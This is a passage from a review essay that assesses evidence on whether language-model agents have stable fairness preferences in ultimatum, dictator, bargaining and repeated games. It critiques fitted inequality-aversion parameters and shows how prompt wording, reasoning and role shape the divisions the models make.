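An offer of 1 from a pie of 2 is an equal split, so accepting it gives no information about envy. Accepting 1 out of 3 shows that α is at most 1. Accepting 1 out of 6 lowers that limit to 0.25, and 1 out of 10 lowers it to 0.125. A responder that accepts 1 unit from every pie therefore has an α between 0 and 0.125, and it may be entirely selfish.

If the analyst treats the lowest accepted offer, 1, as the point where the responder is exactly indifferent, a pie of size N gives α = 1/(N − 2), and the average over pies of 3 to 10 is 0.34. A selfish responder would get the same score, because 1 is also the smallest positive offer it can receive, so the estimate would be an artefact of making offers in whole units.

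The published α of 0.454 is higher still, and implies that a responder needs about 24 per cent of the pie to accept. Such a responder would refuse 1 unit from any pie of 5 or more, and 2 units from a pie of 9 or 10. Its lowest accepted offer would average 1.9 across the nine pies, well above the reported value. The estimate therefore does not fit the behaviour it is supposed to summarise. The main text gives no formula for converting thresholds into α, so it is unclear whether the unit size caused the discrepancy. When the prompt gave the players a gender, the average threshold rose to about 1.5, which corresponds to an α of roughly 0.2 to 0.33, still below the published figure.

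The reported β of about 0.542 comes from Gemma's average offer, which was between 46 and 48 per cent in the versions with gendered players. In the Fehr–Schmidt formula, any β between 0.5 and 1 leads to an offer of exactly half, so near-equal offers cannot distinguish 0.542 from 0.9. A selfish proposer that expects responders to reject offers below 45 per cent would also make similar offers. The paper concludes that Gemma reverses the human pattern by disliking being ahead more than being behind. Correcting α would make this reversal larger, but the reversal remains unproven because β is based on offers made under threat of rejection.

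A finer scale would fix the first problem. If a responder accepts 1 out of 100, α is at most about 0.01.

### Dictator games

In the dictator game, which removes the fear of rejection, people typically give 20 to 30 per cent, according to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026). Many language models give more. When Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, gave GPT-4o 100 points to share with a partner who had none, it split them equally in 99 of 100 trials. They told the model that future interaction was uncertain, which does not entirely rule out giving in the hope of a return.

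In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) ran a larger set of dictator games on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They collected about 120 responses per model in the basic version. The other player could still refuse, but the proposer would then keep the whole pot, so a self-interested proposer had no reason to offer anything. Most models offered close to half, but Gemma 3 always offered nothing and Llama 4 Maverick usually offered little.

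As a check, Cook and colleagues ran a "pie game", in which the other player chooses which of the two portions to take, so even a selfish proposer does best by splitting equally. Nearly every model did. Gemma 3 offered half in the pie game and nothing in the dictator game, so it evidently responded to the rules. The check is less informative for a model that offered half in both games, because a model that always answers "half" would also pass.

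Direct evidence shows that some models missed the change in the rules. Microsoft's Phi 4 justified an offer of 40 per cent by noting that people commonly accept offers of 40 to 50 per cent. That reasoning suits the ultimatum game, but the experimenters had removed the risk of rejection, and a refusal would have given Phi 4 the whole pot.

Comparing the same model's behaviour in both games gives a rough measure of how much of its offer is strategic. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) made this comparison for ten models in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, using five stakes from 20 to 200,000 Indian rupees. They ran each combination of game, stake and starting wealth 150 times. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.1 generally gave less as dictators than they offered as ultimatum proposers. The other five models gave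 more as dictators, which Polachek and colleagues interpret as a failure to distinguish the two games. This result at least means that the risk of rejection does not explain those five models' offers, but it does not establish that they prefer fairness.

How generous a model appears also depends on which human results it is compared with. Polachek and colleagues took their instructions from a study by Andersen and colleagues in villages in Northeast India, where the largest stake was worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. In those instructions, proposers read that the smallest possible offer earns them the most if the responder cares only about money. The villagers offered 19 per cent on average. GPT-5.1 offered 45 per cent, which is more than twice the villagers' average but within the usual human range of 40 to 50 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 offered 4 per cent and Gemini 1.5 Pro 2 per cent.

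Half of the prompts also told the model that it already had 493 rupees. This lowered the offers of nine models, whereas prior wealth had made no significant difference to the villagers' offers. In a prior-holdings test, where both players have the same holdings, such a change would point to share-based fairness. But this prompt gave no information about the responder's wealth, so the result does not show which kind of fairness, if any, the models follow.

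### What fitted parameters can establish

Fitted parameters summarize many choices in a few numbers and, if accurate, predict choices in other games. Cook and colleagues estimated both Fehr–Schmidt parameters from dictator offers, but reported them as logarithms and swapped the usual meanings of α and β. Converted back to the usual labels and scale, the guilt parameter β is between 1.5 and 3.7 for eight of the nine models they could fit, and about 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick. The envy parameter α is between 1.1 and 3.3. They could not fit Gemma 3 because its offers never varied. They cite a meta-analysis that estimated the parameters for people at about 0.42 and 0.49, and conclude that most of the models dislike inequality much more than people do.

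The data do not support such precise estimates. Let p be the share offered. Raising p costs the dictator money and reduces its lead until p reaches one half. Beyond that point, it costs money and puts the dictator further behind. Utility therefore changes at the following rates as p rises:

- below one half, by 2β − 1;
- above one half, by −(1 + 2α).

The model also includes a noise parameter, λ, because a language model does not always make the same offer. The probability of each offer depends only on (2β − 1)/λ and (1 + 2α)/λ, so these two ratios can be estimated from the offers, but α, β and λ cannot all be estimated separately.

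For Mistral 7B, the published estimates are roughly β = 1.81, α = 1.66 and λ = 0.34, but β = 0.80, α = 0 and λ = 0.078 give almost exactly the same probabilities for every offer. The published estimates imply strong aversion to both kinds of inequality, while the alternative values imply no aversion to being behind. A dictator with β = 1.81, but not one with β = 0.80, would destroy a dollar of its own just to reduce its lead. An experimenter could therefore separate the two by letting the dictator destroy money, and could measure aversion to being behind by testing the same model as a responder.

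Part of the conclusion still holds if the Fehr–Schmidt formula describes the models correctly. When offers cluster at one half instead of zero, the formula implies that β is above 0.5, which is higher than either human average. But the formula may not describe the models correctly. *Sparks of Rationality* tests whether models have coherent preferences, for instance whether a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Models that do not reason before answering often failed these tests, so the paper estimates utilities only for reasoning models. Most of the models that Cook and colleagues fitted do not reason before answering.

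Estimated preferences face a stricter test when they are used to predict new choices rather than fit existing ones. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits preferences to models' answers to a set of questions, then uses them to predict choices in the final round of several games, where the models have no future decisions to consider. The predictions differed from the models' actual choices, most consistently for the model's own payoff. Parameters estimated from one kind of question may therefore fail to describe how the same model behaves in a game.

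### Famous games and changes of wording

A model may divide money equally because its training data describes people doing so. Teo (2026) argues in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* that language models retrieve published solutions to well-known games instead of working them out. Teo expects this to produce the textbook answer, which in a dictator game is to keep everything, but most models do not give that answer. The published literature also includes results from human players, and models recall those too. In a reasoning record that Polachek and colleagues reproduce, DeepSeek-R1 recalls that proposers in many experiments offer 30 to 40 per cent.

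Training data could therefore explain a generous offer as easily as a selfish one, and experiments on famous games alone cannot show whether it does. Teo proposes, among other tests, rewording a game to see whether the choice stays the same. Cook and colleagues disguised the dictator game as a currency trade. A trader can offer a position to a buyer at a discount p, and if the buyer refuses, the trader sells at the full market price. As in the dictator game, the trader earns the most by offering nothing, so p = 0. Both Llama 4 models chose a discount of zero in this version, and other models chose discounts closer to zero as the descriptions became more anonymous and technical.

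Cook and colleagues infer from the models' reasoning that the disguise worked at least partly by steering the models away from the academic literature. But the disguise also changed what counts as fair. Few people would call a trader unfair for selling at the market price, while many would object to someone who keeps an entire windfall. Human dictators also give less when they feel more distant from the recipient. A better control would describe two people sharing an unearned sum in an unfamiliar story with unusual numbers. If the model still divided the money equally, it would be less likely that it was simply recalling the famous game.

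Smaller changes in wording can matter as much as a disguise. Llama 4 Scout offered about 1 per cent of the pot when Cook and colleagues asked it to advise the dictator, and about 46 per cent when they addressed it as the dictator. Polachek and colleagues began their prompts by asking the model to respond as a human would, and repeating that request near the end raised offers in seven of the ten models. In *Sparks of Rationality*, prompts that put Qwen3-4B in a sad mood made it refuse unfair offers more often and give more in the dictator game.

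Detailed personas had less effect. Cook and colleagues had seven models play 60 fictional people, each with an age, occupation and home town, and collected about 25,000 responses from each model. The choice of persona explained about 65 per cent of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but less than 6 per cent for every other model. Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant, still offered 45 per cent and justified it in an accountant's terms.

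These differences can make results hard to compare across studies. DeepSeek-R1 gave 28 per cent in Li and Shirado's dictator game and almost nothing in the one run by Polachek and colleagues, whose prompt pointed out that giving the minimum would earn the most. Neither figure alone shows how generous the model is in general. Researchers can address this by using several neutral wordings and reporting the spread of results along with the average.

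### Payoffs that nobody receives

Unlike human subjects, who usually keep what they earn, a language model earns nothing, even if the prompt says it will. The prompt in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* states that the tokens have real monetary value, and Polachek and colleagues used a prompt that promises cash. A model that makes a generous offer may therefore give up nothing that affects its choices.

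This objection would be decisive if "preference" meant a desire for money, but in the behavioural sense it means that the model's choices respond consistently to the stated payoffs. Changing the size of the pot is a poor test of this. Cook and colleagues found that it made almost no difference and took this as a sign of consistent preferences, but a model that ignored the numbers and always answered "half" would produce the same result. Changing the cost of giving is more informative, for instance by using chips that are worth more to one player.

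Another control gives the payoff to someone else. When Araujo and Uhlig asked models to advise a human user on an offer, four of the six proposed smaller offers on average than when playing for themselves. Several of the models Cook and colleagues tested also recommended smaller offers as advisers, although Phi 4 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 still recommended about half. An agent that bargains for a company is closer to the adviser's position because it handles the company's money, so experiments in which the model plays for itself may overstate how generous some models would be in practice.

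### Reasoning and generosity

Many recent models produce a chain of reasoning before they answer. Li and Shirado compared four such models with counterparts from the same developer, with 100 trials of each game per model. All four gave less than their counterparts in the dictator game.

| Without explicit reasoning | Share given (%) | With explicit reasoning | Share given (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.6 | o1 | 42.0 |
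| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 29.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.8 | DeepSeek-R1 | 27.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 32.1 |

The models in each pair may differ in other ways, since developers give reasoning models additional training. Li and Shirado therefore also varied the amount of reasoning within GPT-4o. In their one-round public goods game, four players can each keep 100 points or put them into a pool that is doubled and divided equally among them. Each contributed point returns only half a point to the contributor, so a selfish player keeps everything. GPT-4o contributed in 96 per cent of trials when it answered directly and in 33 per cent when the prompt required 15 steps of reasoning. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also cut contributions by more than half. These results are better evidence that reasoning itself causes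 the change, although contributing to a pool is not the same as dividing a fixed sum.

Other results are similar. In Cook and colleagues' dictator game, the standard Phi 4 offered about 54 per cent when addressed as the dictator, and its two reasoning versions offered 34 to 36 per cent. *Sparks of Rationality* finds that models with reasoning switched on come closer to maximising expected gains across several kinds of decision.

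Reasoning does not make models uniformly selfish, however. All the reasoning models in Li and Shirado's dictator game still gave more than a quarter, which is about what people give. The lowest offer that responders would accept fell slightly from 10 per cent for GPT-4o to 7 per cent for o1, but rose from 10 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 to 22 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. A purely self-interested responder would have accepted any offer. Li and Shirado tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so these effects may differ in size in current models.

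### Stated reasons

Asking a model to explain its choice can reveal a misunderstanding, as when Phi 4 cited acceptance as a consideration in the dictator game, but the explanation is much weaker evidence of what caused the choice. Araujo and Uhlig found that many models kept using the language of fairness after a change of stake or opponent moved them away from equal splits. Some explanations wrongly described the ultimatum game as zero-sum, although a refusal leaves both players with nothing, or appealed to tit-for-tat in a game with only one round.

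One precaution is to check whether asking a model for its reasons changes its choice. Cook and colleagues asked for a justification in only some trials, and most models made nearly the same offers either way. The explanations could still be rationalisations, because a hidden cause could produce the same offer whether or not the model has to explain it.

Testing causes requires intervening inside the model, which Cook and colleagues did with control vectors. They wrote pairs of prompts for the currency trade that differed only in a few words, such as "rationally optimizing" versus "fair and equitable". They recorded how the model's internal activity differed between the two prompts, then added or subtracted a multiple of that difference while the model played the ordinary dictator game.

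Pushing the activity towards self-interest moved offers towards zero, and pushing it towards fairness moved them towards half. Even Gemma 3 began to offer equal splits when the push was very strong. The difference came from the currency trade and still worked in the dictator game, so it was not tied to the wording of a single game. This shows that something inside the models related to fairness and self-interest can change their offers, but not that it produces their offers when nobody intervenes.

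## What happens to the division when agents bargain repeatedly?

Six experiments published between 2024 and 2026 give little sign that language-model agents have stable fairness preferences. An agent with such a preference should divide the same sum in much the same way in the tenth round as in the first. In these experiments, offers drift from round to round, and the division changes with the wording of the prompt, the model's developer and the role the model plays.

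### Offers fall over ten rounds

*Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* provides the clearest evidence that the division changes over repeated rounds. In its ten-round ultimatum game, each of 300 pairs of agents divided 100 Chinese yuan per round. Each agent played a persona based on a respondent to the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. The average offer fell from 40.0 yuan in the first round to 26.9 in the tenth. The rejection rate peaked at 19.0 per cent in round 7, then fell to about 2 per cent by the end.

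In the simulation, the lead that proposers claimed for themselves grew from 20 yuan to about 46, and the ratio of the two shares rose from 1.5:1 to 2.7:1, so neither a fixed gap nor a fixed ratio describes their behavior. A proposer with a stable preference would have behaved differently. If it disliked being ahead enough to offer half (a β above 0.5 in the Fehr–Schmidt formula), it would have offered half every time, as would an agent that splits equally out of habit. A proposer with a target ratio of 60:40 would have kept offering 40.

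The responders are harder to judge, because at least three explanations fit the rise and fall in rejections:

- Each responder may have had a fixed minimum. If proposers kept lowering their offers until they met a refusal, rejections would become common as offers reached the minimums, then rare again once proposers knew where to stop.
- Responders may have become more tolerant as their earnings grew, as a share-based agent that keeps running totals would.
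- Responders may have refused in the middle rounds to get better offers later, then stopped when few rounds remained.

Checking whether any responder accepted an offer in a late round that it had refused earlier would help narrow down the explanations, because a responder with a fixed minimum would never do so. Averages over 300 pairs cannot show this. The third explanation also requires that the agents knew when the game would end, which is unclear because the paper's description of the game includes neither the prompt nor the model.

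The paper describes the pattern as consistent with human behaviour in repeated ultimatum games. But in the human experiments described earlier, offers stayed close to half or moved towards it.

Repetition does not always make agents less generous. In a seven-round trust game in the same paper, Gemini 2.0 Flash agents sent and returned more money as the rounds went on. In each round, one agent receives $10 and can send any part of it to the other. The amount sent triples on the way, and the recipient decides how much to return. Each dollar sent adds two dollars to the total, so both agents can gain from larger transfers, whereas an accepted lower offer in the ultimatum game only moves money from the responder to the proposer.

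The increase in returns is weak evidence about fairness, however, because the prompt included an example answer in which a recipient who had received $15 returned $9 to "reciprocate fairly". The sender still had $5 at that point, so returning $5 would have left both agents with $10. Returning $9 left the sender with $14 and the recipient with $6. An agent that copied the example would therefore look generous but divide the money less equally than one that returned $5.

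### A constant share of a growing surplus

Self-interested bargainers can also produce a constant division, though it looks more like the result of a fairness preference. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra haggle over the price of an item. The seller made the first offer, and the two then took turns until one accepted or ended the conversation. Each agent wrote a strategy before each message, but the other agent saw only the message.

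In one set of negotiations, the seller's cost was always $1,000 and the buyer's value ranged from $1,000 to $2,900. Rubinstein's theory predicts that the seller's share of the surplus stays the same as the buyer's value rises. The share was roughly constant once that value reached $2,000. Its size depended on what the prompt told the agents.

| Prompted attitude of both agents | Who knows both the cost and the value | Seller's share of the surplus |
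|---|---|---|
| Impatient | Both agents | About 78% |
| Patient | Both agents | About 63% |
| Impatient | Only the buyer | About 50% |

The ratio is 3.5:1 in the first row, but it falls to about 1.7:1 when the prompt asks for patience, and to 1:1 when the seller no longer knows the buyer's value. If the agents are aiming for a fair ratio, their idea of a fair ratio changes so much with the prompt that it explains very little. Rubinstein's theory at least predicts that the ratio will fall when the prompt asks for patience.

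The third row also shows that agents can reach an equal split without being any fairer. These agents had the same instructions as those in the first row, but the buyer's extra information roughly cancelled the seller's advantage of going first.

Deng and colleagues also ran 1,000 conversations in which both agents were told to be patient and neither knew the other's limit. When a deal was worthwhile, the price differed from the midpoint between cost and value by an average of about 8.7 per cent of the surplus. The agents couldn't have been aiming for that midpoint, because neither had the information to work it out. Evenly matched bargainers tend to agree on a price near the midpoint whatever they think of fairness.

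The evidence for Rubinstein's theory is weaker than the constant share suggests. Deng and colleagues didn't give the agents a discount factor but inferred one from the seller's share, getting about 0.28 for the impatient agents and 0.59 for the patient ones. Any constant share between a half and the whole surplus corresponds to some discount factor, so only the constancy tests the theory, and the share was less stable for surpluses below $1,000. The impatient prompt also told each agent to close the deal quickly even at a slightly worse price, which is close to telling it to concede.

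When each side's value is private, more recent models divide the surplus in different proportions depending on its size. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) had models bargain with copies of themselves over surpluses of 10 to 90 units, with 20 negotiations at each size. The seller gained more than the buyer when the surplus was small, but the buyer gained more above a surplus of about 50 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 65 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

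Agents that aim for a familiar price would produce this pattern. A seller with a cost of 40 that always settles at 65 earns 25, which is 62 per cent of a surplus of 40 but only 42 per cent of a surplus of 60. Ríos and colleagues found direct signs of this habit in another 100 negotiations per model. Opening offers clustered at round figures such as 50 even though the sellers' values differed, and final prices followed the opening offers closely (a correlation of about 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini).

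In those negotiations, the seller's value was between 20 and 40 and the buyer's was between 60 and 80. A price of 50 is halfway between their average values, so agents that settled on 50 because it is a round number would appear to divide the surplus equally on average.

### Why an accommodating offer is not a fair one

Agents can also reach agreement easily because they give a lot away. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people, two language models from May 2024 and a specialised program in the same trading game. Three players start with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player has a private value for every other colour, drawn at random between $0.10 and $1.00. Players take turns proposing a swap, such as three blue chips for two red ones, until each has made three proposals.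 If both other players accept, one of them is chosen at random to make the trade. Each player earns the increase in the value of its chips.

The specialised program is a Bayesian agent. It assigns a probability to each possible set of private values and updates these probabilities whenever another player accepts or refuses a swap. It then proposes the swap with the highest expected gain for itself. Each game included only people, only language models or only Bayesian agents. The results for the three-colour version were as follows.

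| Players | Share of the possible surplus achieved (%) | Chips given per chip received, accepted swaps | Proposer's average gain, accepted swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59 | 1.04 | $1.21 |
| GPT-4o | 62 | 1.77 | $0.44 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42 | 1.39 | $0.33 |
| Bayesian agents | 80 | 0.94 | $3.17 |

GPT-4o and people achieved almost the same total surplus. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, while GPT-4o offered more than it asked for, and its copies usually accepted. Qian and colleagues report that human proposals were refused more often than GPT-4o's, and that the Bayesian agents' proposals were frequently refused. The Bayesian agents still created the most surplus, so a high acceptance rate does not show that bargaining is efficient.

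It isn't a sign of fairness either. Suppose both agents value green chips at $0.50, but the proposer values blue chips at $0.20 and its partner values them at $0.90. If the proposer trades one blue chip for one green chip, it gains $0.30 and its partner gains $0.40. If it trades two blue chips for one green chip, it gains $0.10 and its partner gains $1.30. The partner has more reason to accept the second offer, but that offer divides the gains much less equally.

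Some of the accommodating offers may have been mistakes. The prompt told the models to make as much money as possible and never to propose a trade that would lose money, but in the two-colour version Gemini 1.5 Pro lost an average of about $0.31 on the swaps it proposed and others accepted. Nobody has gained anything at the start of the game, so even an agent that strongly dislikes being ahead has no reason to propose a loss then. Qian and colleagues suspect that training on cooperative dialogue made the models avoid friction. GPT-4o agents also agreed too readily, often committing chips early and then lacking them when a better trade came along.

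Qian and colleagues interpret the human preference for one-for-one offers as a fairness norm, but equal numbers of chips rarely bring equal gains. Suppose a green chip is worth $0.50 to both players, while a red chip is worth $0.45 to the proposer and $0.95 to its partner. If the proposer trades a red chip for a green one, it gains $0.05 and its partner gains $0.45. Since the values are private, players cannot reliably equalise gains, and equal numbers are a convenient substitute.

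Two smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's o4-mini, took this convention much further, offering exactly one chip for one chip in about 90 per cent of their proposals. The proposer rarely lost money on these swaps but rarely gained much, and the models created considerably less surplus than GPT-4o. Each group has only nine turns, so swapping one pair of chips per turn leaves most of the possible gains unrealised. This is what one would expect if the models split equally out of habit and ignored the payoffs.

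Copies of one model earn the same on average in this game whatever their preferences, because they draw their chip values from the same distribution and take turns in a random order. Equal average earnings among them would therefore not indicate fairness. An accommodating agent also loses nothing on average in self-play, because its copies are equally accommodating. It would probably do worse against a Bayesian agent, but Qian and colleagues did not have the groups play each other.

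### Equal splits that waste the surplus

Agents can split resources equally instead of finding out what each side needs. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) studied this in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, using a game where two agents draw on a common pool of resources such as wood and stone. Each agent has private projects that earn points for particular combinations, such as 50 points for three wood and two stone. The agents exchange up to five messages each, then submit their purchases at the same time. If their combined requests for any resource exceed what the pool contains, both get nothing. Each game lasts four rounds.

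Equal division can be useless when agents need different resources. Suppose the pool holds four units each of wood and stone, and one agent needs all the wood for its project while the other needs all the stone. Splitting each resource equally would leave both projects unfinished, but the agents can finish both if they first tell each other what they need.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 games, totalling 2,880 rounds, against copies of themselves and each other. Both agents requested the same quantity of a shared resource in 12.5 per cent of the rounds, and 48.8 per cent of these rounds had suboptimal outcomes. Claude made equal requests most often, at 15.9 per cent, and GPT-5 mini least often, at 10.7 per cent.

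Averaged over all pairings and scenarios, the published results imply that agents missed the best joint outcome in about 48 per cent of rounds, close to the 48.8 per cent figure for equal splits. If both figures define a suboptimal outcome in the same way, equal splits did no worse than whatever else the agents tried. The 48.8 per cent figure therefore doesn't show that equal splits caused the waste.

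Better evidence comes from a further experiment of 120 games between Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, in which the prompt described both agents' projects in full before they began to talk. Wasteful equal splits fell from 5.0 to 1.7 per cent of rounds. Agents with a firm preference for equal quantities would have kept choosing them, so the equal splits look more like a default for agents that don't know what the other side needs. The result does not rule out a concern for equal payoffs, because agents that can see both sets of projects may choose unequal quantities to make the rewards more equal.

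Removing the wasteful equal splits did not solve the coordination problem. The agents reached the best joint outcome in 50.0 per cent of rounds with full information and 52.9 per cent without it. They settled on a plan early and stuck to it. When a round's outcome was acceptable but not the best possible, they repeated the same allocation 46.7 per cent of the time, compared with 23.1 per cent before.

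This inertia complicates any study of repeated bargaining, since an unchanging division may just be a copy of the last one. In the main experiment, agents facing the same scenario again repeated their joint allocation in 55.1 per cent of cases after a round that stayed within the supply, but in only 0.6 per cent after one that exceeded it. When Yao, Zou and Hawkins erased one agent's memory after every round, the agents repeated a poor but workable allocation 15.9 per cent of the time, compared with 40.7 per cent when both remembered. An experimenter can test whether a stable ratio reflects a preference by erasing the history and seeing whether the agents return to the same ratio.

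The game is also a rough test of whether agents balance their running totals. The best joint outcome often favours one agent, and the scenarios were designed so that it could favour either. Agents that cared about running totals could take turns getting the higher reward. In games that repeated the same scenario, the higher reward switched from one agent to the other in 16.3 per cent of pairs of consecutive rounds, and it alternated through all four rounds in only 2.2 per cent of games. This is weak evidence that agents did not care about totals, because each agent learned the other's reward only if the other disclosed it.

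### Provider, role and prompted patience

If language models shared a common idea of a fair ratio, changing the provider or switching roles would make little difference to the division. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract. The buyer had private information about demand for the product, and the two sides had to agree on a quantity and a payment. The prompts gave the agents the profit formulas and discount factors.

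When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer's average share of the surplus was:

- 40 per cent for OpenAI's models, with a range of 38 to 42 per cent;
- 50 per cent for Google's models, with a range of 44 to 54 per cent;
- 70 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen models, with a range of 53 to 91 per cent.

The average over all nine models was 53.5 per cent, close to an equal split, but the models differed widely. Unlike the players in the chip game, these copies had different roles and different information, so their shares would not necessarily be equal. The buyer's private information could explain why buyers generally did well, but not why Qwen buyers did much better than OpenAI buyers in the same position.

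Google's result looks fair only when its models bargain with each other. Against other companies' models, Gemini took 67 per cent of the surplus as a buyer and 48 per cent as a seller. Qwen took only 27 per cent as a seller. When the leading models of two companies swapped roles, the division changed by 7 to 18 percentage points. Ríos and colleagues found similar role effects in their buyer–seller game, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the strongest sellers but did poorly as a buyer. If these agents aimed for the same ratio in every negotiation, their shares would depend less on their roles.

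The division also depended on how the agents could communicate. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, the buyer's share in negotiations between copies of GPT-5 mini rose from 41.9 to 51.3 per cent. The money at stake was the same, so a preference over payoffs alone cannot explain the shift.

Patience influenced the division most. Liang and Xu attribute 90 per cent of the variation in the division that their design could explain to the discount factors stated in the prompt, and the other 10 per cent to the models' capability, the type of buyer and who proposed first. An agent that aimed for half the profit would have ignored the discount factors. Unlike the people in Zwick and Mak's shekel experiment, the language models divided the surplus largely according to patience, as bargaining theory predicts for self-interested players. However, how much of the variation a factor explains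 depends on how widely the experimenters varied it.

The models did not follow the theory closely in other respects. They took 2.98 rounds on average to agree, while the equilibrium predicts 1.25. They reached agreement in 98.9 per cent of negotiations, but some of these agreements lost money for one side. The least capable models accepted such contracts in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, whereas the most capable never did. Accepting a loss is more likely to be an error in calculation than a concession made out of fairness.

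Liang and Xu point out that a company can choose how patient its agent claims to be, regardless of how much the company actually loses from delay. The agreed ratio may then reflect that choice, and a researcher who sees only the contracts could mistake its effect for a preference of the model.

### The verdict on ratio-based fairness

None of these results specifically supports a ratio preference. Some suggest an equal-split habit, others fit either explanation, and several are evidence against both.

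| Result | Best reading | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models offer one chip for one chip | Equal-split habit | The numbers are equal, but the gains usually are not |
| Agents request equal quantities of a resource | Equal-split habit | Wasteful cases become rare when both agents' needs are known |
| The seller's share stays constant as the surplus grows | Fits a ratio preference or a fixed habit, but also self-interest | The share is not equal, and it changes with prompted patience and information |
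| Prices fall near the midpoint when limits are private | Fits either, but also ordinary haggling | The agents cannot calculate an equal division of the surplus |
| Offers fall from 40 to 27 over ten rounds | Against both, for proposers | A fixed target or a habit of halving would keep offers steady |
| GPT-4o gives 1.77 chips for each chip it receives | Neither | The offers favour acceptance over equal gains |
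| The advantage passes from seller to buyer as the surplus grows | Weakly against a constant ratio | The agents do not know the size of the surplus |
| Provider, role and patience change the division | Against a common target ratio | Agents with one target would divide similarly in all these conditions |

Of the two explanations, an equal-split habit has stronger support, but the evidence is limited. It comes from two small models in the chip game and about one round in eight in the resource game. Agents in both games lacked information about the other side's payoffs, which makes equal numbers an obvious fallback. Many models also make near-equal offers in single-round dictator games, but those offers fit either explanation.

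None of the six experiments was designed to separate ratios from gaps, and none included the reduced-payoff test or the prior-holdings test. They neither directly support nor refute the claim that language models judge fairness by ratios rather than gaps, because the agents never faced the choices that would test it.

Existing set-ups would need only modest changes to test whether the size of past earnings affects how responders treat unequal offers. Before the last round of the ten-round simulation, for instance, an experimenter could give both agents in some pairs earnings of 10 yuan each and both agents in other pairs 1,000 yuan each, then compare how often responders refuse the same unequal offer.

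## Does fairness make cooperation between agents more stable?

In theory, an agent that dislikes being ahead is more likely to keep cooperating because it gains less from defecting, but one that dislikes being behind may abandon cooperation that benefits its partner more than itself. Language-model agents often cooperate in repeated games, but the experiments give little evidence that a fairness preference is the reason.

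### How guilt lowers the critical discount factor

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. In a single round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other player does.

Now let the players meet repeatedly, and suppose that one defection makes both defect for good. Cooperating pays for a selfish player if

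3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

that is, if δ is at least 1/2. Economists call this minimum the critical discount factor.

A player with a guilt parameter of β = 0.2 also earns 5 by defecting. But it is then 5 ahead, so it values that round at 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 4. Payoffs are equal in all the other rounds, so guilt changes nothing else. The condition becomes 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1 − δ), and the critical discount factor falls to 1/3. For any β up to 0.4, it is

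(2 − 5β)/(4 − 5β).

At β = 0.4 this reaches zero, so the player cooperates even in a single round if it expects the other player to cooperate.

For this reason, Duffy and Muñoz-García (2012), in *Patience or Fairness?*, call fairness a "substitute" for patience. They also find that players can sustain cooperation under a wider range of conditions if they know each other's preferences. In a single round, one player's guilt is not enough to sustain cooperation. In the example, a player with β below 0.4 defects, and the other then does better to defect too.

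A dislike of unequal shares can have the same effect. A lone defector takes the whole total (σ = 1), so under the share-based function used earlier, U = x − k(½ − σ)², with k = 4, it also values its 5 at 4. We therefore cannot tell from cooperation in this game whether an agent cares about payoff gaps or shares.

Economists have found a similar effect for firms. In *Tacit Collusion under Fairness and Reciprocity*, İriş and Santos-Pinto (2013) show that firms that repay kindness with kindness and unkindness with unkindness can sustain collusion more easily if they regard collusive prices as kind and punishment prices as unkind.

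A lower critical discount factor does not necessarily make cooperation more stable. In standard theory, an agent with δ = 0.8 can sustain cooperation whether the critical value is 1/2 or 1/3, so guilt makes a difference only for agents whose δ lies between the two. However, Bruttel's *The critical discount factor as a measure for cartel stability?* reports experimental evidence that collusion is harder to sustain when the critical value is higher, even if δ exceeds it.

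### Envy when the gains are unequal

Envy does not change the critical discount factor in the example above, because the defector is never behind, but it makes trusting an unknown partner riskier. Suppose δ = 0.8 and the partner either cooperates until someone defects or always defects. A selfish player should start by cooperating if it sees at least a 14 per cent chance that the partner is the cooperative kind. A player with α = 0.6 values the round in which it is exploited at −3 instead of 0, so it needs a chance of at least 40 per cent.

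Envy does more damage when cooperation pays the two sides differently. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 4 to one player and 2 to the other, while mutual defection pays 1 each. With α = 0.6, the worse-off player values cooperation at

2 − 0.6 × (4 − 2) = 0.8.

This player prefers mutual defection, which is worth 1. More patience doesn't help, because the player also values every future round of cooperation less than the punishment.

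A share-based player may decide differently. It gets a third of the total, so with k = 30 it values cooperation at 2 − 30 × (½ − ⅓)², or about 1.17, and continues to cooperate. It would stop only if k were above 36. Taking turns at the larger payoff could keep the envious player cooperating as well. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, it values rounds with the larger payoff at 3.6 and rounds with the smaller one at 0.8, an average of 2.2.

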